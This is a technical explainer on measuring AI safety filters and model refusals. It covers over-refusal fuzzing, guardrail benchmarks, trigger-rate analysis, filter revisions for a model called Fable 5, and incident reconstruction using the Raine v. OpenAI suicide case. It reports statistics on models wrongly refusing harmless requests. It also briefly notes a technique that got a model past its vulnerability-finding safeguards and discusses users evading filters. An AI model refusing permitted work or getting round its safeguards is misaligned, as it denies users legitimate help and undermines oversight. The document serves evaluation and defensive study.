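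### Searching for harmless requests that models refuse

Fuzzers for language models usually look for harmful requests that get through. *ORFUZZ* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2025) presents one that looks for harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. It tests the models' own refusals, not those of a separate filter, but an operator could use the same method to search for a filter's false alarms.

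The researchers first checked what people consider harmless. Twenty volunteers rated 2,500 request-response pairs from five small open models. They rated as harmful about half of the requests sampled from one widely used collection of supposedly harmless prompts. They agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, they split evenly on a request for help making a convincing replica of a university degree as a film or display prop.

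Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 2,000 of the rated pairs to train a judge model. It estimates how likely people are to consider a request harmful and how likely they are to think the model answered it. The judge had an F1 score of 0.86 on harmfulness and 0.97 on whether the model answered, compared with 0.63 and 0.60 for the best of the other models tested. A filter test would need only the harmfulness judgement, which is the less accurate one, because the log already shows whether the filter triggered. All the labels came from the same 20 people, so the judge may do worse on requests unlike those they rated.

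The search tool sorts its seeds into eight categories and chooses among categories and seeds with this score:

score = *r*/*n* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *r* is the total reward that a category or seed has earned, *n* is how often the tool has tried it and *t* is the total number of tries. The reward for a test is high if the judge considers the request harmless and the model refused it on safety grounds. The first term of the score is higher for categories and seeds that have worked before, and the second is higher for those the tool has rarely tried. After 100 tries, a category with an average reward of 0.6 over 50 tries scores about 1.03. One with an average of 0.4 over only 5 tries scores about 1.76, so the tool would try that one next.

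The tool changes requests in ten ways, such as shortening them, moving them to a new setting or replacing a neutral word with an alarming one. In one example, a question about how to "end" a Python process becomes one about how to "kill" it. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, makes the changes and rewrites its own instructions for making them, based on which versions worked. Each round combines three seeds with three versions of an instruction, giving nine tests, so fifty rounds give 450 tests per model.

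According to the judge, 157 of the 2,250 tests, or 6.98%, produced a wrongful refusal. The rate ranged from 16% for Llama 3.1 to 1.3% for Phi-3.5, which refused six harmless requests. The researchers gave three other methods the same number of tests on the same models. Rewriting harmful prompts into harmless ones produced wrongful refusals in 1.91% of tests, a fuzzer adapted from jailbreak testing did so in 0.58%, and asking DeepSeek-R1 for examples did so in 0.40%. When the researchers stopped the new tool from rewriting its instructions, its rate fell to 3.16%.

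These rates depend as much on how the tests were generated as on the models. The share of tests that revealed a wrongful refusal varied by a factor of 17 between methods, even though the models were the same. None of the figures estimates how often a model refuses harmless requests from ordinary users.

The same caution applies to a set of 1,855 prompts that Zhang, Wang and colleagues assembled from the tool's output. Ten models wrongly refused an average of 63.56% of them. However, the set includes only prompts that at least three of the five original models had already wrongly refused, and those five are among the ten. If their answers don't change between runs, this selection guarantees that those five have an average of at least 60%. The 63.56% average therefore means little by itself, but the set is useful for comparing models or finding a change in one model.

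### A fixed-set test of three cloud platforms

A fixed set of inputs gives every filter the same test, though it can't search for new weaknesses. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, uses one to compare the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 set every filter to its strictest setting, used the same language model behind each, and finished testing before March 10, 2025.

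The set contained 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones. The input filters gave these results:

| | Harmless prompts blocked | Malicious prompts blocked | Malicious prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 65 (53%) | 58 |
| Platform 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 112 (91%) | 11 |
| Platform 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 114 (93%) | 9 |

Platform 3 caught two more malicious prompts than Platform 2, a difference that could easily be chance, and blocked 125 more harmless ones. Its strictest setting may just have a lower threshold for blocking than Platform 2's. Comparing the filters at equal false-alarm rates would better show which one separates malicious from harmless prompts more accurately.

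Both columns depend on which prompts Unit 42 chose. Of the 131 harmless prompts that Platform 3 blocked, 95 were mathematics questions and 25 were requests to review code. All seven false alarms on the other two platforms were code reviews. Platform 3's filter would therefore block a far larger share of harmless prompts at a maths tutoring service than at a travel agency, and its precision at either would also depend on how common violations are in live traffic.

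The malicious prompts came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Unit 42 kept only those that human evaluators judged to have already succeeded against some model, which makes them a harder test than typical harmful requests. But the platforms' developers could have used these public prompts in training, so the results may overstate how well the filters catch new attacks.

Unit 42 also ran the 123 malicious prompts with only the output filters on. The filters blocked two responses on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. In many cases the language model itself refused, so there was no harmful response to catch. To calculate the filters' recall, an analyst would have to divide by the number of harmful responses the model produced. Dividing by all 123 prompts would give 2% or less, but would count those refusals as misses.

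Palo Alto Networks sells products for protecting AI systems and advertises them in the article, so it benefits if built-in filters look inadequate. The article doesn't name the platforms tested, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same products. The results are more than a year and a half old, and the filters have probably changed since.

### When to stop

A fuzzer can go on producing variants forever, so the tester needs a way to decide when further tests are no longer worth running. Böhme noticed that ecologists face the same problem when they survey the insects in a rainforest. They catch some species many times and others only once, and they use the rare ones to estimate how many species they haven't seen. In his framework, each test corresponds to a captured insect and each distinct behaviour of the software to a species. For a filter, each group of similar failures can serve as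 a species.

Suppose a tester has run 10,000 tests and sorted the failures into 240 groups. Thirty of the groups appeared in only one test, and 15 appeared in exactly two. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking German codes in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new group:

chance of a new group = groups seen once / tests = 30 / 10,000 = 0.3%

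The reasoning is that any of the 10,000 tests could have come last, and 30 of them, if last, would have revealed a group that the other 9,999 had not. The 10,000 includes tests the filter got right, since the next test may well be one of those too.

At this rate, the tester can expect to run about 330 more tests before finding another group. The number of groups still unseen comes from a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

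unseen groups ≥ (groups seen once)² / (2 × groups seen twice) = 30² / (2 × 15) = 30

The formula gives a minimum because it is exact only if all the rare groups are equally likely to appear. If some are much rarer than others, more remain unseen. The tester has therefore found at most about 240 of 270 groups, or 89%. The estimate of unseen groups is also imprecise because so few groups were seen once or twice, and its 95% interval runs from about 12 to 74.

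Böhme also gives a formula for predicting how many new groups further testing would find. In this example, it predicts about 3 from another 1,000 tests and about 19 from another 10,000. By then, finding one more group would take about 900 tests. The operator can compare that effort with the harm that one more unknown weakness might cause. Ecologists advise against predicting further ahead than twice the original sample.

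If none of the 10,000 tests had revealed a failure, the Good–Turing estimate would be zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives a better upper limit of 0.03%. Testers of ordinary software can also count the new paths their tests take through the program, even when nothing crashes. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the chance of discovering a new path is then an upper bound on the chance of an error. This method doesn't carry over to filters, because a correct verdict leaves no comparable trace.

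### What can distort the estimates

The estimates depend on how the tester groups failures. If the 10,000 tests produced 1,200 failures and each failing input counted as its own group, the estimated chance of finding a new group would be 1,200 / 10,000, or 12%. If the tester grouped the same failures only by policy category and each category had many failures, the estimate would be zero. The tester should set the grouping rule before the run and choose groups that correspond to weaknesses an engineer could repair separately.

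The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high if one test reveals several related groups, which can happen when each test is a whole conversation. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, correct this by counting the tests that contain a group seen only once, instead of counting the groups. If the 30 groups came from 20 conversations, the estimate would be 0.2%, not 0.3%. On ordinary software, their method's typical error was about a fifth of the usual method's.

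A more serious difficulty is that both formulas assume every test has the same chance of revealing a given group, but a fuzzer that keeps successful variants as seeds changes those chances as it runs. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing too soon, since reaching the intended level of risk could take orders of magnitude longer.

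The estimated number of unseen groups can also be too high. In one of Böhme's examples, a learning fuzzer tested an image-reading program. After 12 hours, it had found 4,944 paths through the code, 447 of them once and 70 twice. Chao's formula, which is supposed to give a minimum, estimates about 1,430 unseen paths from these counts. After a full week, the fuzzer had found only 448 more, and the new estimate of the total was 5,408, which means the earlier estimate of unseen paths was about three times too high.

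Researchers haven't settled how to correct for this. One proposal is to trust the estimates only once the number of groups seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The invented run doesn't meet that rule yet, with 30 groups seen once and 15 seen twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out experiments to test the rule in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose changing the size of the sampling unit, which checks an estimate without requiring the true total. A tester could treat every 50 tests as one unit, count how many units each group appears in and estimate the total again. If the result changes a lot, neither estimate is reliable.

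The safest approach is to search and measure in separate runs. The tester first lets the loop learn freely, then fixes the seeds, the kinds of change and the share of tests for each cell. A second run with these fixed settings satisfies the assumption that the chances stay constant, and only tests from that run should enter the formulas.

### What the generator never produces

Even a perfect estimate covers only the inputs that the generator can produce. Böhme makes the same point about ordinary fuzzers, and compares them to a net that doesn't catch species smaller than its mesh. Suppose the generator in the invented run writes in eight languages, and the filter misses every violation in a ninth. The tester would still count 240 groups, with 30 seen once and 15 seen twice, so the estimates would still be 0.3% and 30 unseen groups.

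The 0.3% is also not the chance that the next user or a skilled attacker will find a new weakness, because they, like other fuzzers, choose their inputs differently from the generator. In the tests by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a tester using only the weakest method would have seen wrongful refusals in 0.4% of tests and might have concluded that little was left to find.

A grid cell without failures can mean that the filter works there or that the tests were poor. The table shows four invented cells for fraud. An example is valid if reviewers agree that it breaks the policy and reads like something a person might write.

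| Language | Tests | Valid examples | Misses | Plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 98 | 6 | 2% to 13% |
| Portuguese | 100 | 95 | 0 | 0% to 3% |
| Swahili | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0% to 7.5% |
| Tamil | 0 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

A chart showing only misses would make the filter look weakest in English and equally good in the other three languages. Even the limit for Portuguese is too favourable if all 95 examples are variants of two seeds. The limit also applies only to violations like those in the examples. If nearly all the examples scored above 0.99, they were probably blatant, and the filter might still miss subtler violations.

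A tester can check the examples against misses from real traffic. Reviewers found 40 misses near the threshold in the random sample described earlier, and the tester can assign each one to its cell in the grid. If 12 fall in cells where the fuzzer found no failures, the examples in those cells were too easy or too unlike real requests. The tester can then use those 12 misses as seeds for the next run.

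## Explaining changes in trigger rates over time

A random sample or a fuzzing run describes a filter during one period. Between such measurements, operators mostly watch the trigger rate, which eventually changes. The change can come from a shift in recall, in false alarms or in how common violations are, and each of these has several possible causes.

Chance is the first explanation to rule out. If a filter averages 5,000 triggers a month and they occur independently, the monthly count will usually be within about 140 of that average. A fall from 5,000 to 4,000 triggers in a million requests (0.50% to 0.40%) is therefore far too large to be chance. But a filter that averages 60 triggers a month can drop to 45 by chance. Triggers from one account often come in bursts, so real counts vary more than they would if triggers were independent.

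### Causes and the fields that separate them

Two fields help here in addition to those listed earlier: an account identifier and the version of the main model.

| Cause | What the log tends to show | Useful fields |
|---|---|---|
| More or fewer violating requests | The rate moves across many accounts while the filter version stays the same | Account, filter version |
| New filter or threshold | The rate jumps at the moment of release | Filter version, threshold, score |
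| New model or product | The rate moves on one route, or the routes' shares of traffic change | Route, model version |
| One heavy user | Triggers rise far more than the number of accounts with a trigger | Account |
| Evasion | Some accounts stop triggering but keep asking about the same subject | Account, score, stored text |
| Leaving or rephrasing after a block | Users send fewer or more requests after a trigger | Session, time, action |
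| Logging fault | More requests have no verdict | Request identifier, error |

It makes sense to check for missing records first, because that takes minutes and a fault there makes the other comparisons worthless.

A new product can change the overall trigger rate even if the filter and the existing traffic stay the same. Suppose a service with 5,000 triggers in a million requests adds a coding tool that brings 250,000 requests and almost no triggers. The rate falls from 0.50% to 0.40%. Separate rates for each route would show that the new tool caused the drop. A new main model can also change how often an output filter triggers, because a model that refuses more harmful requests produces fewer harmful answers for the filter to catch.

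Evasion is the hardest cause to recognise because successful evasion lowers the trigger rate, just as better behaviour would. A growing number of scores just below the threshold is a warning sign. But disguised content that scores very low doesn't produce this sign, and only sampling or a second detector is likely to find it.

### Counting by request, conversation and account

In a hypothetical example, a filter triggers 5,000 times one month and 7,000 times the next, while total traffic stays the same. The table shows three ways this could happen.

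| | Triggers | Conversations with a trigger | Accounts with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Next month, one heavy user | 7,000 | 3,050 | 2,001 |
| Next month, more rephrasing | 7,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Next month, more people | 7,000 | 4,200 | 2,800 |

The request count alone doesn't show whether a rise in triggers comes from one account running a script or from 800 more accounts. The script might call for a suspension, while the additional accounts might mean that a news story has made a subject popular or that a way of misusing the model is spreading.

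Triggers per conversation can rise because people rephrase their requests or because software retries a declined request on another model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes such retries as an option for developers.

Per-conversation trigger rates depend on how long conversations are. If each request has an independent 0.5% chance of triggering a filter, a conversation of five requests has a 2.5% chance of containing a trigger, and one of 20 requests has a 9.5% chance. If a service's users move from short chats to long coding sessions, its per-conversation rate will rise even if its per-request rate stays flat.

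### Separating the filter from the traffic by replay

The filter and the traffic often change in the same month. Replay can separate their effects if the service has kept the old filter and the new traffic. Suppose the trigger rate falls from 0.50% to 0.40% after a new filter version goes live. The analyst runs the old filter on the new traffic and gets 0.48%.

filter's part = new filter on new traffic − old filter on new traffic = 0.40% − 0.48% = −0.08 points

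traffic's part = old filter on new traffic − old filter on old traffic = 0.48% − 0.50% = −0.02 points

The new filter accounts for four fifths of the fall in the trigger rate. If the new version differs from the old one only in its threshold, the analyst can skip the replay and apply the old threshold to the logged scores.

The analyst can also run the new filter on the old traffic. If the trigger rate is 0.43%, the filter accounts for −0.07 percentage points of the change and the traffic for −0.03. This split differs from the first because the change in traffic affects the two filters' trigger rates differently. Both splits are valid, and a report can give both or their average.

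Replaying only a sample of the requests takes less compute but may not be precise enough. In a random tenth of the million new requests, the old filter would trigger about 480 times, and the 95% interval for its rate would be about 0.44% to 0.52%, which is too wide to show whether the traffic changed. The part of the change due to the filter can be estimated more precisely because both versions run on the same requests. If 110 requests trigger only the old version and 30 trigger only the new one, the interval for this part is about −0.06 to −0.10 points. Even a full replay gives only weak evidence of a change in the traffic here, since the difference of 200 triggers is only twice its standard error.

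This split explains the fall in triggers but doesn't show whether the filter got worse. To find out, reviewers have to read the requests on which the versions disagree. The next table gives possible results for the full million requests.

| | Requests | Found violating |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions triggered | 3,700 | 3,300 |
| Only the old version triggered | 1,100 | 110 |
| Only the new version triggered | 300 | 60 |

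The old version caught 3,410 violating requests and the new one caught 3,360. Nobody knows how many both missed, but the total number of violating requests is the same for both versions and cancels out:

new recall / old recall = new version's catches / old version's catches = 3,360 / 3,410 = 98.5%

If the old version's recall on this traffic was 82%, the new version's is about 81%. Precision rose from 71% to 84%. If 700 of the 1,100 requests that only the old version flagged had been violations, the new version's recall would have been 84% of the old version's, or about 69%, with the same trigger rates.

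### What replay cannot recover

Some users leave after a filter blocks a request, and others reword it until it passes or they give up. Replay doesn't account for these reactions, because it treats the stored requests as if users would have sent them whatever the filter did.

In the example, the old filter would have blocked some requests that the new one let through. Suppose 100 of those blocks would each have led the user to try twice more, and the old filter would have flagged both attempts. Those 200 triggers are missing from the new traffic because the users weren't blocked and had no reason to retry. They account for the whole 0.02 points that the replay attributed to the traffic, so the new filter would have caused the entire fall.

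Deliberate evasion also distorts the comparison. People trying to get past the new filter choose wordings it misses, and the old filter may catch some of these because nobody wrote them to evade it. The old filter therefore looks stronger in replay than it would have been had it stayed in service. The new filter gets a similar advantage on old traffic.

How much users can adapt depends partly on what they see. When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, users were not notified if its safeguards against helping to develop frontier language models acted. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made these safeguards visible after complaints. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as explaining that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", whereas invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. A change like this could raise the trigger rate because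 the filter is broader and because users who now know to rephrase may trigger it again.

Replay also has technical limits, because a blocked request has no full response for an output filter to check, and a filter that uses the main model's internal computations can't run on a different model's. A better way to include users' reactions is to randomly assign accounts to the old or new filter during the same weeks and compare the two groups. The split should be by account because a user who encounters both filters may react to the mix, and those reactions can't be attributed to either filter.

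### Frozen probe sets

A frozen probe set is a fixed collection of labelled inputs that the operator sends to the filter regularly, such as every night and after every release. Because the inputs don't change, a lasting change in the results must come from the filter or something else in the service. If the trigger rate falls while the probe results hold steady, a change in traffic is the more likely cause.

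The probe set should contain both violating and harmless inputs, including many difficult ones. A filter that always scores blatant violations at 0.99 could weaken considerably before it missed any of them. Analysts should also compare results item by item as well as in total. If a filter that caught 360 of 400 violating probes now catches 352, it may have lost 12 and gained 4. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, which is a reason to run more probes before concluding that the filter has declined.

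Probe sets go out of date. Developers who repair every failed probe gradually fit the filter to the set, so the filter's score on the set rises faster than its recall on real traffic. New subjects and new kinds of evasion appear that the set doesn't contain. The policy can also change, which makes some labels wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, says that the model allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If a probe containing such a request is labeled "violating", a correct pass would now count as a miss.

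An operator can keep the old probe set for continuity and add a new one every few months, drawn from recent confirmed violations and harmless requests. Both sets should run together for a while. If the filter catches 90% of the old violating probes and 78% of the new ones, the old set has probably become too easy. The analyst should then plot the two sets as separate lines, because joining them would make the catch rate appear to fall by 12 points when it hadn't.

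### Probing live systems from outside

Researchers without access to a company's logs can still send its systems the same inputs repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) did this with a system called AI Watchman. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, fixed the version of each page, and translated them all into Chinese. Every two weeks, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to repeat each page. Every week, they sent the pages directly to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a content filter that developers can call separately.

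In September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 1.2%, and DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The moderation endpoint flagged 2.4%, mostly for violence. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less, but AI Watchman also detected unannounced changes. Between August 18 and September 1, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic, Israel's global image, rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint did not show this rise.

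With about ten pages per topic, a change of 40 percentage points is only about four pages, so repeat tests matter. When GPT-4.1 began refusing pages about abortion in September, Dai and colleagues sent it four pages 100 times each. It always refused "History of abortion" and never refused the control, "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating the page in other ways the remaining 12. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the scheduled runs. If a model has a 75% chance of refusing a page, two single runs will give different results 37.5% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably increased, but could only speculate about why.

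The measuring method can also create a trend. AI Watchman recognises most refusals by set phrases, and the move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list. With the old list, a change of wording would have looked like a fall in refusals. From August 15, the system also retried with a shorter text whenever a model rejected a page as too long. Length was the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in its first run. The headline rates also leave out responses that summarise or cut the text without saying so, which newer models do more often. Part of GPT-5's lower rate may therefore reflect a different way of refusing.

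Cost explains some of these choices. One run cost about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly runs would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year, and repeating them enough to calculate error bounds could make the annual cost a hundred times higher.

Most of these results concern the models' own refusals, not a separate filter, and the pages are encyclopedia articles that should rarely trigger anything. The results can reveal a change in false alarms but provide very little information about recall. As Faulkner and colleagues point out, results from this kind of probing apply to the inputs the researchers chose, not to the traffic a filter receives in production.

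### The 2026 revisions to Claude Fable 5's filters

Anthropic changed the filters on its Fable models several times within three months, for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on triggers |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with very broad filters | High from the start |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends access after a US export order | No traffic |
| July 1 | Access returns with a new cybersecurity classifier | More on routine coding |
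| August 7 | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | Far fewer on biology |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 launches with revised cybersecurity safeguards | Fewer than at Fable 5's launch |

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filters deliberately block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology, the launch version blocked almost every query.

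The July change shows how triggers can rise without an increase in misuse. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. An analyst who saw only the trigger count might have concluded that attacks on the service had increased.

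A safety margin also makes precision harder to define. In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as penetration testing. They should allow benign uses, such as debugging. Low-risk uses, which can serve attack or defence, fall in between. Many of them pass, but the classifiers still block a large fraction. If 1,000 triggers comprised 300 prohibited or high-risk uses, 500 low-risk uses and 200 benign ones, precision would be 80% if low-risk uses count as violations and 30% if they don't. Reviewers who record the class of each trigger can recalculate precision when the margin changes.

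In August, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules to spell out exempt harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms, but kept virology, toxicology and molecular design blocked. The company consulted internal and external experts before producing new training data from the rules. It reported an 85% fall in biology triggers and a check on harmful content and dual-use research (research that could serve good or harmful ends), but gave no recall figure for either version.

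Recall could have stayed the same despite such a large fall, because the launch version flagged so much harmless material. Suppose it triggered on 10,000 biology requests, of which 300 contained content that Anthropic still wants to block, and the new version triggers on 1,500 of the same requests. If those include all 300, the new version catches everything the old one did, and precision rises from 3% to 20%. If they include only 150, recall has halved. Some loss of recall would be certain only if more than 15% of the original triggers contained such content, which is unlikely for a filter that stopped nearly all questions about biology.

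The launch version is also a good reference for measuring recall. It blocked almost all biology, so its triggers should include nearly every harmful biology request that wasn't disguised. Reviewers could learn most of what they need from a random sample of the 8,500 requests that the new version no longer flags. If they read 1,000 and found no violations, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 26 violations among the 8,500. The new version would then still catch at least 92% of the violations the old one caught (300 of 326). It would also help if Anthropic published how many requests each version caught from the same labelled set of harmful and dual-use requests, along with the size of the set.

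Neither test would show how people respond to the new rules. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and detailed exemptions give them more kinds of harmless request to imitate. Measuring that response requires evidence from after August 7, both from red-teaming the new version and from reviewing samples of the biology requests it passes. Reviewers have to draw those samples within 30 days of the requests, because Anthropic then deletes traffic on these models in almost all cases. On the day of the revision, the stored traffic went back only to about July 8, so requests from the launch week were probably already gone.

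Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards, so analysts can compare biology triggers before and after September 1 without a change of filter, though the main model is different. Cybersecurity triggers are harder to compare. Anthropic says the new safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but the launch filters predate the July classifier, and the policy on finding vulnerabilities has also changed. To separate these effects, an analyst would need to run the same requests through the June, July and September filters and label them under one version of the policy.

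## Reconstructing an incident from filter logs

Trigger rates and samples describe thousands of requests at once. But after a death, an attack or a large fraud, investigators usually need to know what the filter detected in one person's use of the service, when it did so and how staff responded. They can often find out by combining the filter log with stored conversations and records of human decisions.

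### Setting the scope and keeping the records

Investigators should write down which accounts and dates they will cover before they read any conversations. They can start at the account's creation and stop when the service learned of the harm. Starting at the first alarming message would make the timeline depend on someone's judgment of which message that was. Investigators should also include any other accounts the same person used and record how they linked each one, since a wrong link would put a stranger's messages into the timeline.

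Next, ideally on the same day, the service suspends scheduled deletion for these accounts and copies the conversations, uploaded files, filter records and reviewers' notes. It also needs to save the filter version, thresholds and written policy that applied at the time. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, lets investigators show later that nobody has altered the copy. The service should finish these steps before anyone runs a new classifier on the conversations, in case the system overwrites the old scores.

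### Building one timeline

The chat servers, the filter and the reviewers' queue may each keep their own clock, so investigators convert all timestamps to UTC. Daylight saving time changes the conversion, so 4:00 a.m. in California is 11:00 UTC in April but 12:00 UTC in January. Clocks can also drift. If the filter's log typically shows requests 40 seconds before the chat servers recorded receiving them, the filter's clock is at least 40 seconds behind theirs.

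A record may also have more than one time. If a filter runs overnight, a trigger dated 02:00 may refer to a message sent the previous afternoon. The timeline needs both the message time and the verdict time, or the filter will appear to have reacted faster than it did.

Investigators then join the records, starting from the complete list of messages and attaching each filter verdict by its request identifier, so that messages without a verdict remain visible as gaps. Next, they add human actions, such as opening a case, sending a warning, suspending the account or calling the police. Reviewers often work on whole accounts, so it takes some effort to establish which messages a reviewer saw. For example, someone who opened a case with three flagged messages may not have read the other thousand messages in the account.

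### Four types of failure

Reviewers label every message in the period under the policy that applied when the user sent it. Each violating message either received a timely response or falls into one of four types of failure.

Suppose an account sent 1,800 messages, of which 60 broke the policy. The filter sent triggers scoring above 0.9 to reviewers but didn't block any messages. The service aimed to act within 24 hours of a trigger.

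| Type | What the records show | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Never examined | No verdict | 6 |
| Examined and missed | A verdict, but no trigger | 30 |
| Triggered without action | A trigger that led to no response | 16 |
| Acted on late | A response after the deadline | 5 |
| Acted on in time (no failure) | A response within the deadline | 3 |

Each type of failure needs a different fix. The six unexamined messages might come from an outage or an exemption, which a better classifier wouldn't address. The 30 misses require work on the classifier or its threshold. The 16 triggers without action scored too low to reach a reviewer, so the service could have acted on them by changing one rule. More reviewers would have helped with at most five messages.

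The response deadline has to come from a rule that existed before the incident. If investigators choose it afterwards, they can make almost any response look late or prompt. For a two-stage filter, investigators should also record which stage passed each missed message.

### How long each step took

The same account gives three delays.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
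| First violating message | March 3, 09:10 | – |
| First trigger | March 12, 21:40 | 9 days 12.5 hours |
| Reviewer opens the case | March 15, 16:40 | 2 days 19 hours |
| Service suspends the account | March 16, 10:40 | 18 hours |

The whole process took just over 13 days, and 73% of that time passed before the filter first triggered. Even an instant review would have left the user active for more than nine days.

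The first delay is the least certain because it depends on a label that someone assigned later. If the message of March 3 was ambiguous and the first clear violation came on March 11 at 09:40, the time to first trigger falls from nine and a half days to 36 hours. A report should give both figures.

Some triggers never get a review, and leaving them out of the average review time makes a service look faster than it is. Suppose reviewers open six of ten triggers after an average of one day and haven't opened the other four after 30 days. The reported average would be one day, even though 40% of the triggers were still unreviewed after a month. Reporting the share of all triggers reviewed within a day, a week and a month avoids this problem.

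### Scores from the time and scores from later

The filter records a live score when the user sends a message. A retrospective score comes from replaying the stored message later. It can show whether today's filter would catch the message, but not what the service detected at the time.

Confusing a message's original score with its score from a newer version of the filter can make a report misstate the type of failure. Suppose the filter gave a message a score of 0.31 in January, below its threshold of 0.5, and a newer version gives the same message 0.93 in August. The January filter missed the message, but a report that gave only the 0.93 would suggest that the service ignored a strong warning.

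A score can depend as much on the input as on the filter version. The same message may get a low score from a classifier that reads one message at a time and a high score from one that reads the whole conversation. Every score in a reconstruction should therefore come with the date of the run, who ran it, the filter version, the threshold and the exact text or image scored. If any of these is missing, investigators should list the score separately from the live scores.

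### Hindsight when people relabel messages

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias affects reviewers who read old messages after a tragedy. A remark that looked like a dark joke in January can look like a clear warning to a reviewer who knows what happened in April.

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by mixing the messages with similar ones from accounts that have no known connection to any harm. Reviewers read each conversation in order, without seeing later messages or knowing which account led to the investigation. Suppose reviewers who know the outcome mark 52 of 100 messages as violating, while reviewers who don't know it mark 34. The difference of 18 is a rough measure of hindsight bias. If the second group also marks 30 of 100 messages from the comparison accounts, the messages alone did little to distinguish the investigated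 account from the others.

Blind review of a famous case is difficult because reviewers may recognise it. A judge model may not be a neutral substitute, because its training data may include news coverage of the case. Labels that staff recorded before the harm are the best evidence of what a reviewer could have recognised, although they show only what those particular people thought.

### Raine v. OpenAI

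Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26 and later amended their claim. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) includes these figures from OpenAI's moderation technology:

| Measure | Figure in the complaint |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Of these, scoring over 50% | 181 |
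| Of these, scoring over 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Self-harm score of the last image he uploaded | 0% |

More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, and a filter with a 90% threshold would have triggered on only 23.

The complaint presents the figures as what OpenAI's systems recorded in real time, but it doesn't identify who extracted or calculated them, when, or with which version of the filter. The Raines included the same figures in their first filing, before they would ordinarily have had access to OpenAI's internal records through the court. They did have conversations from their son's devices, and any developer can send text and images to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, so someone working for the family could have calculated the scores after his death. The complaint attributes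 the image score to that endpoint, which makes this explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

The answer affects how an investigator should classify the messages.

| | If OpenAI recorded the score at the time | If someone calculated it later |
|---|---|---|
| 377 flagged messages | Triggered; without action if no response followed | Could be any of the four types |
| Last image | Examined and missed, if it broke the policy | Could be any of the four types |

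If someone sent the image to the endpoint by itself, the classifier scored it without the months of context that the complaint argues OpenAI's system had by then. ChatGPT's replies in the final conversation, quoted in the complaint, show that the main model detected the danger. That model had the conversation as input, so its replies are not evidence about the separate filter.

The weekly figures are also hard to interpret without the full log. The start of December to April 11 is about 19 weeks, and a steady rise from 2.5 to 20 flagged messages a week over that time would total only about 215. Either some weeks had far more than 20, or many of the 377 flagged messages came from outside that period. The complaint also doesn't specify whether the 377 were all the teenager's own messages or included ChatGPT's replies. A table of flagged messages by week and sender would resolve both questions.

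His use of ChatGPT rose at the same time, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, according to the *First Amended Complaint*. If "a few dozen" means 40 and each chat is one message, about 1% of his messages were flagged in both January and April. An alert based on the weekly number of flagged messages would therefore have gone off, but one based on the percentage flagged might not have. The number is probably the better signal when a person may be in danger.

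The complaint also cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the moderation endpoint can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. If one message in 1,000 concerned self-harm, a filter that never triggered would be 99.9% accurate but have a recall of zero.

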